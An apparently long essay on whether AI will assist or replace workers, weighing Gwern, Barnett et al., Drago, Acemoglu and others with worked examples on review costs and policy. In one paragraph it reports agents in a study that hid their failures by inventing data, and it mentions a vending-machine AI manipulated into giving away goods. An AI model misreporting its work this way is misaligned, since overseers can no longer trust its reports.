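Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case that AI could remain a tool. He described software as first calculating which action would best achieve some aim, then either explaining the result to the user or carrying out the action. For example, Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Programmers can separate these two steps in nearly all software, so Karnofsky expected that they could also do so with very capable AI. He thought such AI would be safer if it only gave advice.

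The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), argued that this arrangement wouldn't last. People mostly want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, and would be happy not to drive there. A person who has to approve each action also slows everything down, and the delay matters more as the AI improves. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

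speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

Here h is the share of the time that the person takes, and k is how many times faster the AI makes the rest. Suppose a claim takes an hour, including six minutes for the clerk's decision. Without AI, removing the decision would save only a tenth of the time. If AI does the other 54 minutes of work 100 times faster, the claim takes about 6.5 minutes, and the clerk's decision takes up 92 per cent of that. Removing the decision would now make the process 12 times faster, although the clerk works as quickly as before.

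An insurer can reduce the delay by paying a hundred clerks to decide claims in parallel, but this doesn't work for a firm that trades shares in fractions of a second. Gwern gives the example of Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its trading software went wrong. He thinks no profitable firm in that business could have afforded enough people in the loop to prevent the loss.

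Gwern also expects AI that acts to become more intelligent than AI that only advises. An agent can always limit itself to advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act. It may be much better, because it can choose what to learn from. For example, a system might have to find the score, between 0 and 1, above which an insurer's experts approve a claim. It would need roughly 1,000 randomly chosen past claims to locate the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose which scores to ask about, it can halve the range with each question and needs only 10, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

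The economic half of the argument gives more reason than this half to expect that AI will replace people. Most of the "actions" that Gwern lists take place inside the computer, such as looking more closely at one part of an image, computing for longer on a hard problem, or selecting training examples. A system can do all of that and still hand its conclusions to a clerk. Today's models also learned much of what they know by predicting text that somebody else had collected, which involved no actions.

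### A thousand rooms

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, turn the economic argument into a forecast. They accept that AI will assist people for a while, but only because its abilities are limited. Their example is cleaning rooms, which could be improved by giving a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, or by building a robot that cleans by itself. Even a well-equipped cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at the same time. Barnett et al. think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so full substitutes will prevail whatever anybody decides now.

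Much of the essay argues that it matters little what any one inventor chooses to work on, because people keep arriving at the same inventions independently. Two men working an ocean apart discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found a civilisation that had developed irrigation, street grids and tax officials on its own.

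Barnett and colleagues allow for exceptions. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did much the same job, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. But nuclear weapons had no substitute, and states kept building them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons, because any nation that refused it would quickly fall behind.

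This forecast comes from the founders of Mechanize, which describes itself, in a passage quoted in *You Better Mechanize*, as a start-up developing virtual work environments. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. They have a stake in the forecast, which is a reason to check the argument carefully. The argument has a gap, because simultaneous discoveries suggest that someone will invent a thing once the ingredients exist, but don't show that everyone will then use it for everything. By the essay's own account, societies can hold a technology back if they have a good substitute, so the forecast depends on whether a person with AI is a good enough substitute for AI alone. The answer could easily differ between tasks such as cleaning a room and refusing a claim.

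### Learning from corrections

As with the steering that Unger and Narayanan propose, an assistant's records of what people do can help developers build its successor. Gwern points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained only on their work gets no examples of how to deal with the consequences. Go programs trained only on human games, for example, could struggle against crude strategies that no good player would try.

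Once people work with an AI assistant, the records include its mistakes and what people did about them. Suppose an insurer's model recommends refusing a claim for a burst pipe, and a clerk overrules it and notes that the policy covers frost damage. The insurer now has a record of the error and of the policy term the model missed.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, showed on a small scale how such records can help. They asked an agent to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, and it made the figures up. Then they gave it a record of how a person had done the job, reading the bills one at a time and combining the results at the end, and it did the task correctly. Giving it a record didn't help with another task, in which it couldn't navigate the folders to the files it needed. The agent probably had the right plan for that task but couldn't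 carry it out.

An insurer could slow the shift from assisting clerks to replacing them by forbidding its software vendor to train on the clerks' corrections. But developers have other sources of training data, such as the records Meta and Mercor collect of people at work, and simulated offices where models practise. Data from assistants is convenient because customers produce it for free, but developers could probably do without it.

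### When a reviewer is worth the money

A firm that cares only about cost should keep a person checking the AI's work as long as

cost of a review < error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

Suppose, for illustration, that a review costs $20, the reviewer catches half the errors, and each missed error costs $500. Review then breaks even at an error rate of 8 per cent, because 0.08 × 0.5 × $500 is $20.

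| AI's error rate | Loss per error | What a review saves on average | Gain after paying $20 for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $500 | $50 | $30 |
| 8% | $500 | $20 | $0 |
| 4% | $500 | $10 | −$10 |
| 4% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $980 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, the firm has a reason to drop the reviewer and accept the remaining errors. But if an error costs $50,000, the firm has a strong reason to keep the reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that one confidence threshold won't suit every field on a form. A wrong digit in an account number, for example, does more damage than a misspelt street name.

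So under the rule, the claims office may still need people, but very few of them. If only 200 of an insurer's 10,000 claims are large enough to justify a review, people would still decide the most important cases, and the insurer would need about a fiftieth of the reviewing time.

The cost of a review also depends on how busy the reviewer is. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office in which every minute spent checking one draft delays the others in the queue. If those delays add $15 to the $20 cost of each review, the break-even error rate in the example rises from 8 to 14 per cent, and more drafts go out unchecked. A faster AI lengthens the queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents on software teams can produce more changes without giving anyone more time to read them.

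Errors have the opposite effect when they spread. If an agent builds on its own unchecked mistakes, the last few actions left unreviewed add the most harm. In a cost model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a firm whose average unreviewed action does a third as much harm as a review costs would do best to review about a fifth of the actions. If errors didn't spread, the firm in this model would do best to review none.

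The reviewer need not be a person, however. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran 540 sessions in which a Claude model checked drafts written by another model. The instructions gave 3 minutes as the time needed to look something up and 10 hours as the time lost to a missed error, so checking every line was worthwhile once the error rate passed 4.5 per cent. In nearly every session the model checked either everything or nothing, and the switch from nothing to everything came near that rate. In a separate comparison of 20 sets of documents, neither a weaker model with a review stage nor a stronger model working alone let any errors through, but the review stage made the first arrangement more than twice as expensive.

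If an AI reviewer costs almost nothing and catches 45 per cent of the errors, paying a person $20 to catch half of the rest is worthwhile only when the original error rate is above about 14.5 per cent. As error rates fall, careful checking may therefore remain worthwhile long after it stops making sense to pay a clerk to do it.

### A collaborator may be wrong

Acemoglu and colleagues expect that in most cases AI will be better at collaborating with experts than at automating their work, because a tool that automates a task has to be more reliable than one that assists an expert. Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up values or a robotic surgeon that failed in the middle of a bypass. As another example of automation failing, they cite an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations. A stethoscope or a laser level, by contrast, can be useful without being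 infallible, because the doctor or builder supplies the judgement.

They are right about surgery, but most work tolerates more failure than their examples suggest. In the illustration above, the insurer stops paying for reviews once the AI gets fewer than one claim in twelve wrong, because the mistakes then cost less than paying a person to look for them. At $50,000 per error, the AI would have to be "near-flawless", since the break-even error rate is 0.08 per cent, or one in 1,250.

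The argument also weakens as AI improves. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the core tasks of teachers, nurses and craft workers are unsuited to full automation "at least at present". AI has quickly become able to automate more programming work, as the port of Bun showed, but automatic tests did much of the checking in that project. Few hospitals or classrooms have anything like those tests, so automation may progress more slowly there than in programming.

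Firms may also keep human reviewers because, as they trust AI with larger jobs, each mistake can do more damage. An agent that manages a whole payment system can send everybody the wrong amount, while a mistake in drafting a letter affects only that letter. If the error rate falls from 8 per cent to 1 per cent while the average loss per error grows from $500 to $4,000, the expected loss stays at $40 per job, so a $20 review is as worthwhile as before.

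### Wheels, solar panels and customers

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) is a direct reply to Barnett and colleagues. In the title, Drago compares their view to the doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He co-founded Workshop Labs, so he has a commercial stake as well.

Drago's best historical example is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys and built broad paved roads, but had no carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull them. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. A society can therefore have what it needs for an invention and still go without it for centuries. This refutes the claim that everyone develops the same technologies in the same order. It is less effective against the claim about AI, because that claim depends only on competition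 between firms that can copy each other, and an insurer can't overlook its rivals' software for that long.

Drago then turns to energy, which Barnett and colleagues had treated as an easy case because it has many sources. Solar power wasn't competitive at first. Governments and investors paid for it anyway, manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and now it can compete with fossil fuels. Drago thinks AI that helps people could follow a similar learning curve. He adds that very few researchers can advance the field, so what they decide to build affects what arrives first.

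One weakness of the comparison is that the person's wages don't fall along the curve. Suppose an assisted job uses $30 of a worker's time and $10 of computing, while AI alone does it for $12. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the assisted job costs $31 and the automated one $1.20, so the assisted job goes from about three times the price to about 26 times. To stay competitive, it would have to save a great deal of the worker's time or produce something that AI alone can't. Drago expects people's local knowledge and judgement to produce something AI alone can't, and the subsidy could allow time to find out.

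Some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2025 that the most aggressive forecasts for that year were of "stumbling agents" and that helpful tools were plainly worth more than agents. Agents have since caught up, at least in programming.

Drago also argues that companies serving people who fear being replaced will get feedback faster, because these people will pay for tools that keep them in the market and far outnumber the firms buying automation. The review threshold doesn't apply to these customers. An employer compares the value of a worker's contribution with its cost, but a worker buys a tool if it raises her own income, however cheap the automated alternative is. Workers' demand for these tools is therefore likely to survive where employers' demand for reviewers does not.

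Her clients still compare prices, though. A translator with an excellent tool may find plenty of work only by charging little more than the AI does. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In the model, people may keep some work that isn't essential to growth, but wages converge to the cost of the computing that could replace them, and labour's share of income goes to zero. Drago recognises a version of this problem and wants to start now, because if too many people lose their income first, they won't be able to afford the tools.

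One can also accept most of the determinism and reject the conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, written by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that the United States, Canada, Australia and India all left British rule, but the different ways they left still affect them today. Reaching full automation later, with better laws, could likewise make a lasting difference. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that humanity might become better at acting together, and a coordinated civilisation could choose its technologies. Coordination would change the insurer's calculation, since a firm loses no customers by paying for reviews if every competitor has to pay for them too.

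### Does the person still add anything?

The threshold applies only if a reviewer catches some errors and never creates any. In chess, that condition eventually failed. According to Gwern, grandmasters playing "advanced chess" with a computer in the late 1990s at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. A few years later, the machines proposed the moves and people, not always grandmasters, added a good deal by choosing among them. From around 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so people may remain useful for longer in work where they disagree about what a good outcome is.

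*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the person was better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

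Two tasks from one experiment show what this means. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who were good at a task could also tell when to overrule the AI. If each error cost $500, having a person review the AI's answers would save the firm $85 a case on the bird task but lose it $20 a case on the hotel-review task, before wages. A higher loss per error increases both the savings from a helpful reviewer and the losses from a harmful one, so high stakes alone don't give a firm an economic reason to keep people involved.

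These averages may be too pessimistic about what people could learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same studies and found that a typical one gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about whether they had been right. When experiments gave people both the AI's explanations and the correct answers afterwards, the combination tended to beat the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. With explanations alone, it tended to do worse, by 0.31. The 0.30 estimate is uncertain, and no study had varied the feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. A claims clerk may not get such feedback anyway, since she might learn that she wrongly refused a claim only months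 later or never.

Better displays don't reliably solve the problem either. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

Wang and colleagues hired 48 professionals to do 16 complete office tasks, such as analysing data or designing a web page, and gave the same tasks to four agent systems. The agents' success rates were between 32.5 and 49.5 per cent lower than the professionals', and several agents hid their failures by inventing data. But on tasks that both completed, agents took 88 per cent less time. People charged $24.79 a task on average. The researchers estimated costs for two of the agents, and the more expensive one cost $2.39 a task.

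At those prices, an agent that failed in 40 more cases out of every hundred would be the better buy only if each failure cost less than $56. If later agents failed in just 5 more cases per hundred, that threshold would be $448. The agents in the study date from 2025, so the threshold for an employer today is probably between $56 and $448, or higher.

Working together did help in one of Wang and colleagues' tests. An agent got stuck looking for its files, so a person found them and the agent did the analysis. The pair finished 69 per cent faster than a person alone. The person helped by making up for one particular weakness in the agent, which a developer could fix. Wang and colleagues also report that professionals who used AI for single steps worked faster, while those who handed over the whole task worked more slowly because they had to check and repair the result. That comparison rests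 on about nine pieces of work of one kind and three of the other.

Studies from 2026 still find cases where people contribute. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports preregistered classroom experiments in which both the people and a language model improved decisions about how much stock to order. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining people with AI, especially in reading scans and tests. The studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, and a benefit over a doctor working alone wouldn't show that the doctor improves on the AI working alone.

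In Vaccaro and colleagues' data, human-AI combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions, so creative work looked like the safest area. But *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) found that teams of language models substantially outperformed human teams on six practical problems, and that the models' best idea scored 58 per cent higher than the best human one. If the earlier pattern holds, adding people to those teams might now make the ideas worse, but a comparison between all-AI and all-human teams can't show whether it would.

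### Losing the work and losing the decision

All of this concerns whether people are useful in producing something, not whether they have the right to decide about it. In Barnett and colleagues' example, the cleaner loses the work when robots clean the thousand rooms, but the people who live there still decide when the robots come in and what they may throw away. Some of these residents can have a clean room for the first time. *human agency at stake* makes the related argument that automation is inevitable but that its inevitability isn't what curtails human agency.

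The reverse can also happen. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a company can put a person into the process who sees too little, arrives too late, or lacks the time to check or the authority to stop the work. Like the technician with the headset, this person has a job but makes no decisions. Gwern describes American drone crews under similar pressure, with too few pilots for the number of flights and signs that their approval was becoming a formality.

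People often keep the right to decide even where they would fail the review threshold. A patient may refuse an operation although the surgeon knows more about it, whether or not such refusals improve the average result. A society could treat some insurance or welfare decisions the same way, but it would have to pay for this. With a 4 per cent error rate and a $500 loss per error, each compulsory $20 review prevents an average of $10 in losses, so an insurer with a million claims a year would spend a net $10 million to keep people in charge of them. If the reviewers approve everything because they have no time to read the claims, the insurer would spend $20 million without keeping people in charge.

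It is harder to say whether such rights would last once people no longer do the work, because people have defended them partly by being needed. *Water Above the Ocean* raises this concern while accepting much of the case for automation. A householder who owns the robot can still send it away, but a tenant whose landlord owns it would need a contract or a law to do the same, and a court willing to enforce it.

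## What follows for strategies that put empowering AI first?

Supporters of several AI strategies accept that machines may eventually be able to do most work, and want society to have better tools, habits or laws by then. For example, a right to refuse a landlord's robot would protect tenants better if lawmakers settled it before the robot arrived. Most of these strategies depend on amplifying AI being separable from displacing AI, though in different ways, and a few hardly depend on it at all.

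### Changing the order

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that society probably can't prevent a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast technologies develop and in what order. Bostrom proposed using this influence to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He called this *differential technological development*. In biology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

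He also considered spillover, and counted an advance that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security unless a responsible country makes it. His strategy therefore requires technologies that can be advanced independently. But he listed both AI that surpasses people and technology that makes people smarter as worth promoting, rather than treating them as rivals, because either could help with other dangers.

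In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say the approach requires anticipating what a technology will do and changing when it arrives relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. These abilities are close to the first two tests of separability. An earlier abstract of the paper (2022) adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which matters for AI because so many firms already use general-purpose models.

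Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, explains in *Differential Technology Development* which kinds of technology to speed up. A *safety* technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does at a power station. A *defensive* technology, such as a seat belt, protects people without fundamentally changing the risky technology. A *substitute* provides the same benefit with less risk, such as solar power in place of coal.

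Amplifying AI is mostly meant as a substitute for AI that replaces people. An insurer that uses it gets claims handled quickly, but a clerk still makes the decisions. A better model may improve both this system and one that replaces the clerk, whereas a better solar panel doesn't make coal cheaper to burn, so the comparison with solar power is weaker than it looks. Amplifying AI can also be defensive, as when a chatbot helps someone contest a benefits ruling that software produced, but the benefits office can buy the same model to defend the ruling.

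Sandberg himself thinks the approach is less likely to work with general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. He thinks it works best when the safer technology acts directly on the problem and people can judge it by fairly uncontroversial criteria. New encryption that resists quantum computers is a good example, because its purpose is clear. But he also notes that the approach has an advantage over bans. If 20 foundations consider a useful project and 19 mistakenly reject it, the last one can still fund it, whereas stopping a harmful project would require all 20 to refuse.

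Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a related philosophy called *d/acc* in 2023 and developed it in Buterin (2025). The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. In his 2023 essay, he recommended building AI tools now instead of highly autonomous agents. Later, virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces would connect people and AI more tightly, until any superintelligence was a combination of both. He conceded in 2025 that this plan had felt disconnected from the rest of the essay.

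Buterin wants technologies that keep people safe whoever is in charge, so their protection has to be durable. An air filter meets this standard because it's hard to attack anyone with one, but an AI tool doesn't if a programmer can turn it into an agent by putting it in a loop. The advice to build tools before agents therefore assumes more separability than the advice to build air filters, and has less to support it.

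### How much of the gain is left

A short calculation shows what spillover does to these strategies. Suppose a funder pays for work that improves amplifying AI by x. A share s of the improvement carries over to displacing AI. The companies that build displacing AI then exploit it m times as well, perhaps because they have more engineers or can run more copies. The funder changes the gap between the two kinds of AI by

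x − (m × s × x) = x × (1 − m × s)

Amplifying AI improves its relative position only if m × s is below 1. The table shows the result for a project with x = 10. The values are illustrative, not measured.

| Share that carries over (s) | How much better the other side exploits it (m) | Improvement in displacing AI | What remains of the funder's 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
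| 0.6 | 1.5 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 12 | −2 |

With s = 0.6, only a tenth of the gain is left when m is 1.5, and when m is 2 the funder has helped replacement more than empowerment. So a project can fail even when well over a third of what it produces is useful only for empowering people. A funder might estimate s fairly well from the research alone but would learn nothing about m, which depends on the market. Intercom's price list suggests that m could be large in customer support, since a vendor can earn almost 11 times as much by replacing a worker there as by assisting one. In a hospital where the law requires a doctor to decide, m might be well below 1.

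A project with a favourable result can still shorten the time before AI can do the job alone. Suppose displacing AI improves by 10 units a year without the funder. In the third row of the table, the funder's project adds another 9 units, so AI can do the job alone almost 11 months earlier. That may be worthwhile if better tools let people compete with AI for longer. But if the main hope is that lawmakers will act first, the project leaves them less time. An advance that is neutral in Bostrom's sense has the same drawback.

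Funders also need to compare the figures with what would have happened anyway. If a large company was about to make the same improvement, the funder has added almost nothing to either kind of AI. This is a reason to look for useful work that companies neglect, even when s is moderately high.

Critics of Buterin's 2023 essay argued that if superintelligence may be only about six years away, people must slow bad technologies as well as accelerate good ones. Buterin found this criticism especially compelling, and his proposals in response include a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed a new permission every week, and nobody could exempt a particular machine. Such a pause would slow both AI that empowers people and AI that replaces them, so it doesn't depend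 on separating the two. It would help only if people used the time for something else, such as passing laws or training staff.

### Narrow models and personal models

Some strategies try to separate the two kinds of AI in the technology itself, for example by building powerful systems that work in only one field. A model trained only on protein structures can help a biologist but can't write to an insurance customer, so improving it does very little to displace clerks.

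Building narrow AI protects people in other fields but not necessarily those in the same one. A model that only reads insurance claims might be useless to a law firm and could still replace every clerk in the claims office. Narrow systems also compete with general-purpose models that customers already pay for. A vendor can make a general model behave like a narrow one by restricting the software around it, but a customer may be able to remove the restriction. A narrow strategy is therefore most promising where a specialised model does something that general models do badly, and where the people in that field have plenty of other work that depends on the model's results.

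Another option is a model that serves one person. Buterin imagines somebody with an immune condition in 2042. Their assistant runs on their own equipment and recommends restaurants with clean air during an outbreak. Nobody else controls the assistant, and cryptography protects the data that other people contribute to it. Drago's company, Workshop Labs, wants to give people similar control over models that learn from their work.

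If these assistants use the same underlying model as everyone else's, whether they are personal depends mostly on who holds the data and who can change the instructions. Suppose a developer invents a way to learn a translator's style from 500 of her translations. The method works equally well for her and for an agency that wants to stop paying her. It gives her an advantage only if she has the 500 translations and the agency doesn't. Her contract probably determines who can keep them, and many employers would insist on keeping copies.

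A personal model can therefore keep empowering its owner for as long as she controls it, even if the research behind it has a large spillover. She could use it to work faster, check an employer's claims or prepare for a negotiation. She would still compete with firms that run the same base model without her, so the strategy gives her more control over her own tools than over the market for her work.

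### Tools that help groups decide

Other strategies focus on applications rather than on changing the model, particularly applications that help people reason and act together. Buterin's examples include Community Notes, pol.is and prediction markets. Community Notes lets users of a social network attach corrections to misleading posts, and favours notes that people with different views agree are helpful. On pol.is, participants vote on one another's statements, which can reveal points of agreement between groups that seemed opposed. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices serve as estimates of how likely those events are.

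A better general-purpose model could improve all three by summarising arguments, translating statements or finding evidence, and those improvements would spill over to an insurer too. But much of the effort in a public consultation goes into persuading residents to take part, agreeing on how proposals reach a vote and giving the result some legal force, none of which helps an insurer replace its clerks. A funder who pays for this work can expect a low s even if the software runs on a model everybody shares.

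An application that empowers people can still turn into one that replaces them. A town council that has run ten consultations might ask a model to predict what residents would say in the eleventh instead of asking them. The predictions could even be accurate. Replacing the participants in a prediction market might not matter much, because most people who use a forecast only want it to be right. But residents in a consultation are supposed to make the decision, not just supply information about what they would decide.

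These tools could also help with a problem that a better assistant can't solve. In the earlier invented example, each of 1,000 people gained by handing business to an AI agent, but all were worse off once everyone did it. A tool that helped them discover this and agree on a limit could leave everyone better off without any change to the agents, though they would still need a way to enforce the limit.

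### Nine policies for the workplace

The policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose mostly target adoption, the stage at which employers choose what to buy and how to use it. The table lists their nine policy directions and adds what officials would have to tell apart for each to work.

| Policy | How it is meant to help | What officials must tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Shape AI in health care and education | Governments use their spending to favour tools that support staff | Tools and working practices that support staff from those that replace them |
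| Build AI expertise in government | Specialists advise agencies that buy or regulate AI | Nothing directly |
| Direct research grants | Researchers study how AI can support good decisions and learning | Research that mainly helps people from general progress |
| Hold competitions | Several teams compete for public money, as in some American defence research | Good results from bad ones |
| Rebalance taxes | Hiring and training carry the same marginal tax as equipment and software | Spending on people from spending on capital |
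| Enforce competition law | New firms can try business models that don't rely on automation | Fair competition from unfair |
| Give workers a voice | Unions and others influence how firms use AI | Nothing, if workers judge the tools themselves |
| Discourage "expertise theft" | Workers gain legal ownership of their expertise and creative output | Whose work the developer used |
| Loosen licensing rules | People with AI tools can do tasks now reserved for other professions | Tasks that they can do safely from those they can't |

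Most of these policies don't require anyone to classify a technology. Changing tax rates is the clearest example. Suppose that, before tax, a job costs a firm $100 if a person does it and $110 if software does. With a 25 per cent tax on labour and 5 per cent on software, the person costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the firm automates the job even though this uses more resources. If both taxes were 15 per cent, the person would cost $115 and the software $126.50, so the firm would keep the person without any official having examined the software.

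Taxing labor and software equally won't save jobs that AI can do far more cheaply, though. In the earlier example, an assisted job uses $30 of a worker's time and $10 of computing, while AI alone does it for $12. Moving from uneven to even taxes would reduce the cost of the assisted job from 3.8 times that of the automated one to 3.3 times. A tax on software falls on AI that assists workers as well as AI that replaces them, so the main benefit for assisted work comes from making the worker cheaper to employ.

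Governments have more leverage in health care and education because they pay for so much of both. American public insurance programmes covered $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and public money pays for about 92 per cent of American schooling. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, and in less than a decade their use spread from roughly 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all of them. A large buyer can therefore spread a technology quickly, although getting hospitals to install software is easier than making sure they use it to support nurses.

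A buyer can also set conditions on what it pays for. Sandberg describes how the United States limited online gambling in 2006 without outlawing it, by stopping banks and card companies from processing payments. Some people got around the rule, but it prevented a large market aimed at Americans from developing. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that public insurers could set payment rates for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. An insurer could go further and pay only if the nurse examined the patient and made the decision. A hospital might use the same AI model as a fully automated clinic, but it would have a reason to keep the nurse.

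Workers are sometimes better placed than officials to see what a tool does. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how the call-centre company Teleperformance used AI to analyse live video from the homes of its staff in Colombia. The system logged people as idle if they didn't use a keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers a screenshot if it detected someone eating or looking at a phone. These workers kept their jobs but lost some control over their day, so a tax that favours employment wouldn't have helped them, though a union with a say over monitoring might have.

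Liability rules also work at this stage. Buterin wants people who use AI to be liable for the damage it causes, and developers or providers to be liable too where users couldn't pay. He thinks this would encourage "mecha suits for the human mind", which regularly respond to what the wearer wants, over systems that sustain themselves. Suppose customers could recover enough to raise the insurer's loss per error from $500 to $2,000. With an error rate of 4 per cent, the $20 review in the earlier example would then save $40 on average instead of $10, so it would be worth paying for. However, the insurer might still prefer an AI reviewer, and nobody can sue merely because a clerk no longer decides.

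Acemoglu returned to these questions in *The Humanist Review of AI*. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026), he thinks a change of perspective matters more than any single policy. He wants to create demand among companies for tools that support workers, show through working examples that such tools succeed, keep markets open to new business models, and invest in the necessary infrastructure. If the models are shared, working examples could be especially useful, because other employers can copy the arrangement without building a new model. But they can also copy only the software and leave out the part that kept people in charge.

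### What it costs to keep AI as an assistant

A government could go further and let AI advise people but never act alone. Ide and Talamàs examined this choice in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). In their model, as Quispe and Xu summarise it, AI turns computing power into agents that either do tasks themselves, like co-workers, or only assist people, like co-pilots. People with different amounts of knowledge work in a hierarchy and choose their occupations. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists benefits the least knowledgeable.

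An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows why this might happen. Out of every 100 problems, a novice can solve the easiest 40, an AI the easiest 70 and an expert the easiest 90. If the AI may only advise, a novice who uses it can solve 70. His employer still needs him for every problem, so his work becomes more valuable. The expert gains little, because the AI knows less than she does and the novices bring her fewer questions.

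If the AI can also work alone, it solves the same 70 problems without the novice, so his employer has no reason to pay him more than it costs to run another copy of the AI. The expert becomes more valuable because she can solve 20 of the 30 problems that the AI doesn't solve, and there may be a great many such problems.

The restriction also reduces output. Suppose a novice with AI advice and a copy of the AI working alone can each attempt 100 problems a month and solve 70 of them. Ten novices solve 700, and extra computing can't raise that number. A firm that can run 50 copies solves 3,500 before the expert starts on the rest. More generally, if markets work well, allowing autonomous AI shouldn't lower total output, because a firm that does better with an assistant can still choose one. The loss from the restriction grows as AI improves and computing gets cheaper. It falls partly on people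 waiting for a diagnosis or an answer about their benefits, many of whom are no better off than the novices.

The evidence only partly fits this picture. The support workers' assistant helped novices most, as the model predicts for AI that doesn't act alone. For coding agents, Quispe and Xu suggest that the gain depends on how much a person has left to explore and whether they can specify and check the work, rather than simply on their skill. They also cite a model by Catalini and colleagues (2026) in which people's limited capacity to verify results becomes the bottleneck as carrying out the work gets cheaper.

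One could allow autonomous AI and share the gains. In the example, the firm solves five times as many problems, so a tax could leave the novices richer than the restriction would. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how secure the payments are, which was Brynjolfsson's worry about a fully automated economy. A novice whose employer needs him has some power of his own, which a transfer wouldn't replace. The restriction would preserve that power but lower output.

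That sacrifice would be harder to make if other countries didn't make it too. Bostrom analysed a similar problem in an appendix about the distant future, where beings who spend resources on valuable but unproductive activities compete with others who don't. Taxes could protect them, but not if rival societies had no such taxes and outgrew the rest. He pointed out that if property rights hold, being outcompeted means ending up with a smaller share of the total, but the less productive side may keep everything it had. If property rights don't hold, it can lose everything. Similarly, a country that kept its AI to assistance might become poorer relative to other countries while its citizens grew richer, as long as its neighbours respected its borders and laws.

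It would also be hard to enforce. Sandberg concludes from the history of attempts to control technology that bans can work when the equipment is large and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. Millions of firms have a reason to let AI act alone, and a short program on an ordinary computer can be enough. A rule for a few kinds of decision, such as refusing welfare benefits, would be more realistic, because the offices that make them are easy to find and may already have to keep records.

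### Does steering need too much foresight?

The economics writer Noah Smith doubts that society can push entrepreneurs to build technology that augments people instead of replacing them. This is the central claim of Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023), which he reviews in Noahpinion's *Book Review* (2024). He agrees that the effects of technology depend on how people use it, which he calls close to a truism, but he thinks the book doesn't adequately support its central claim.

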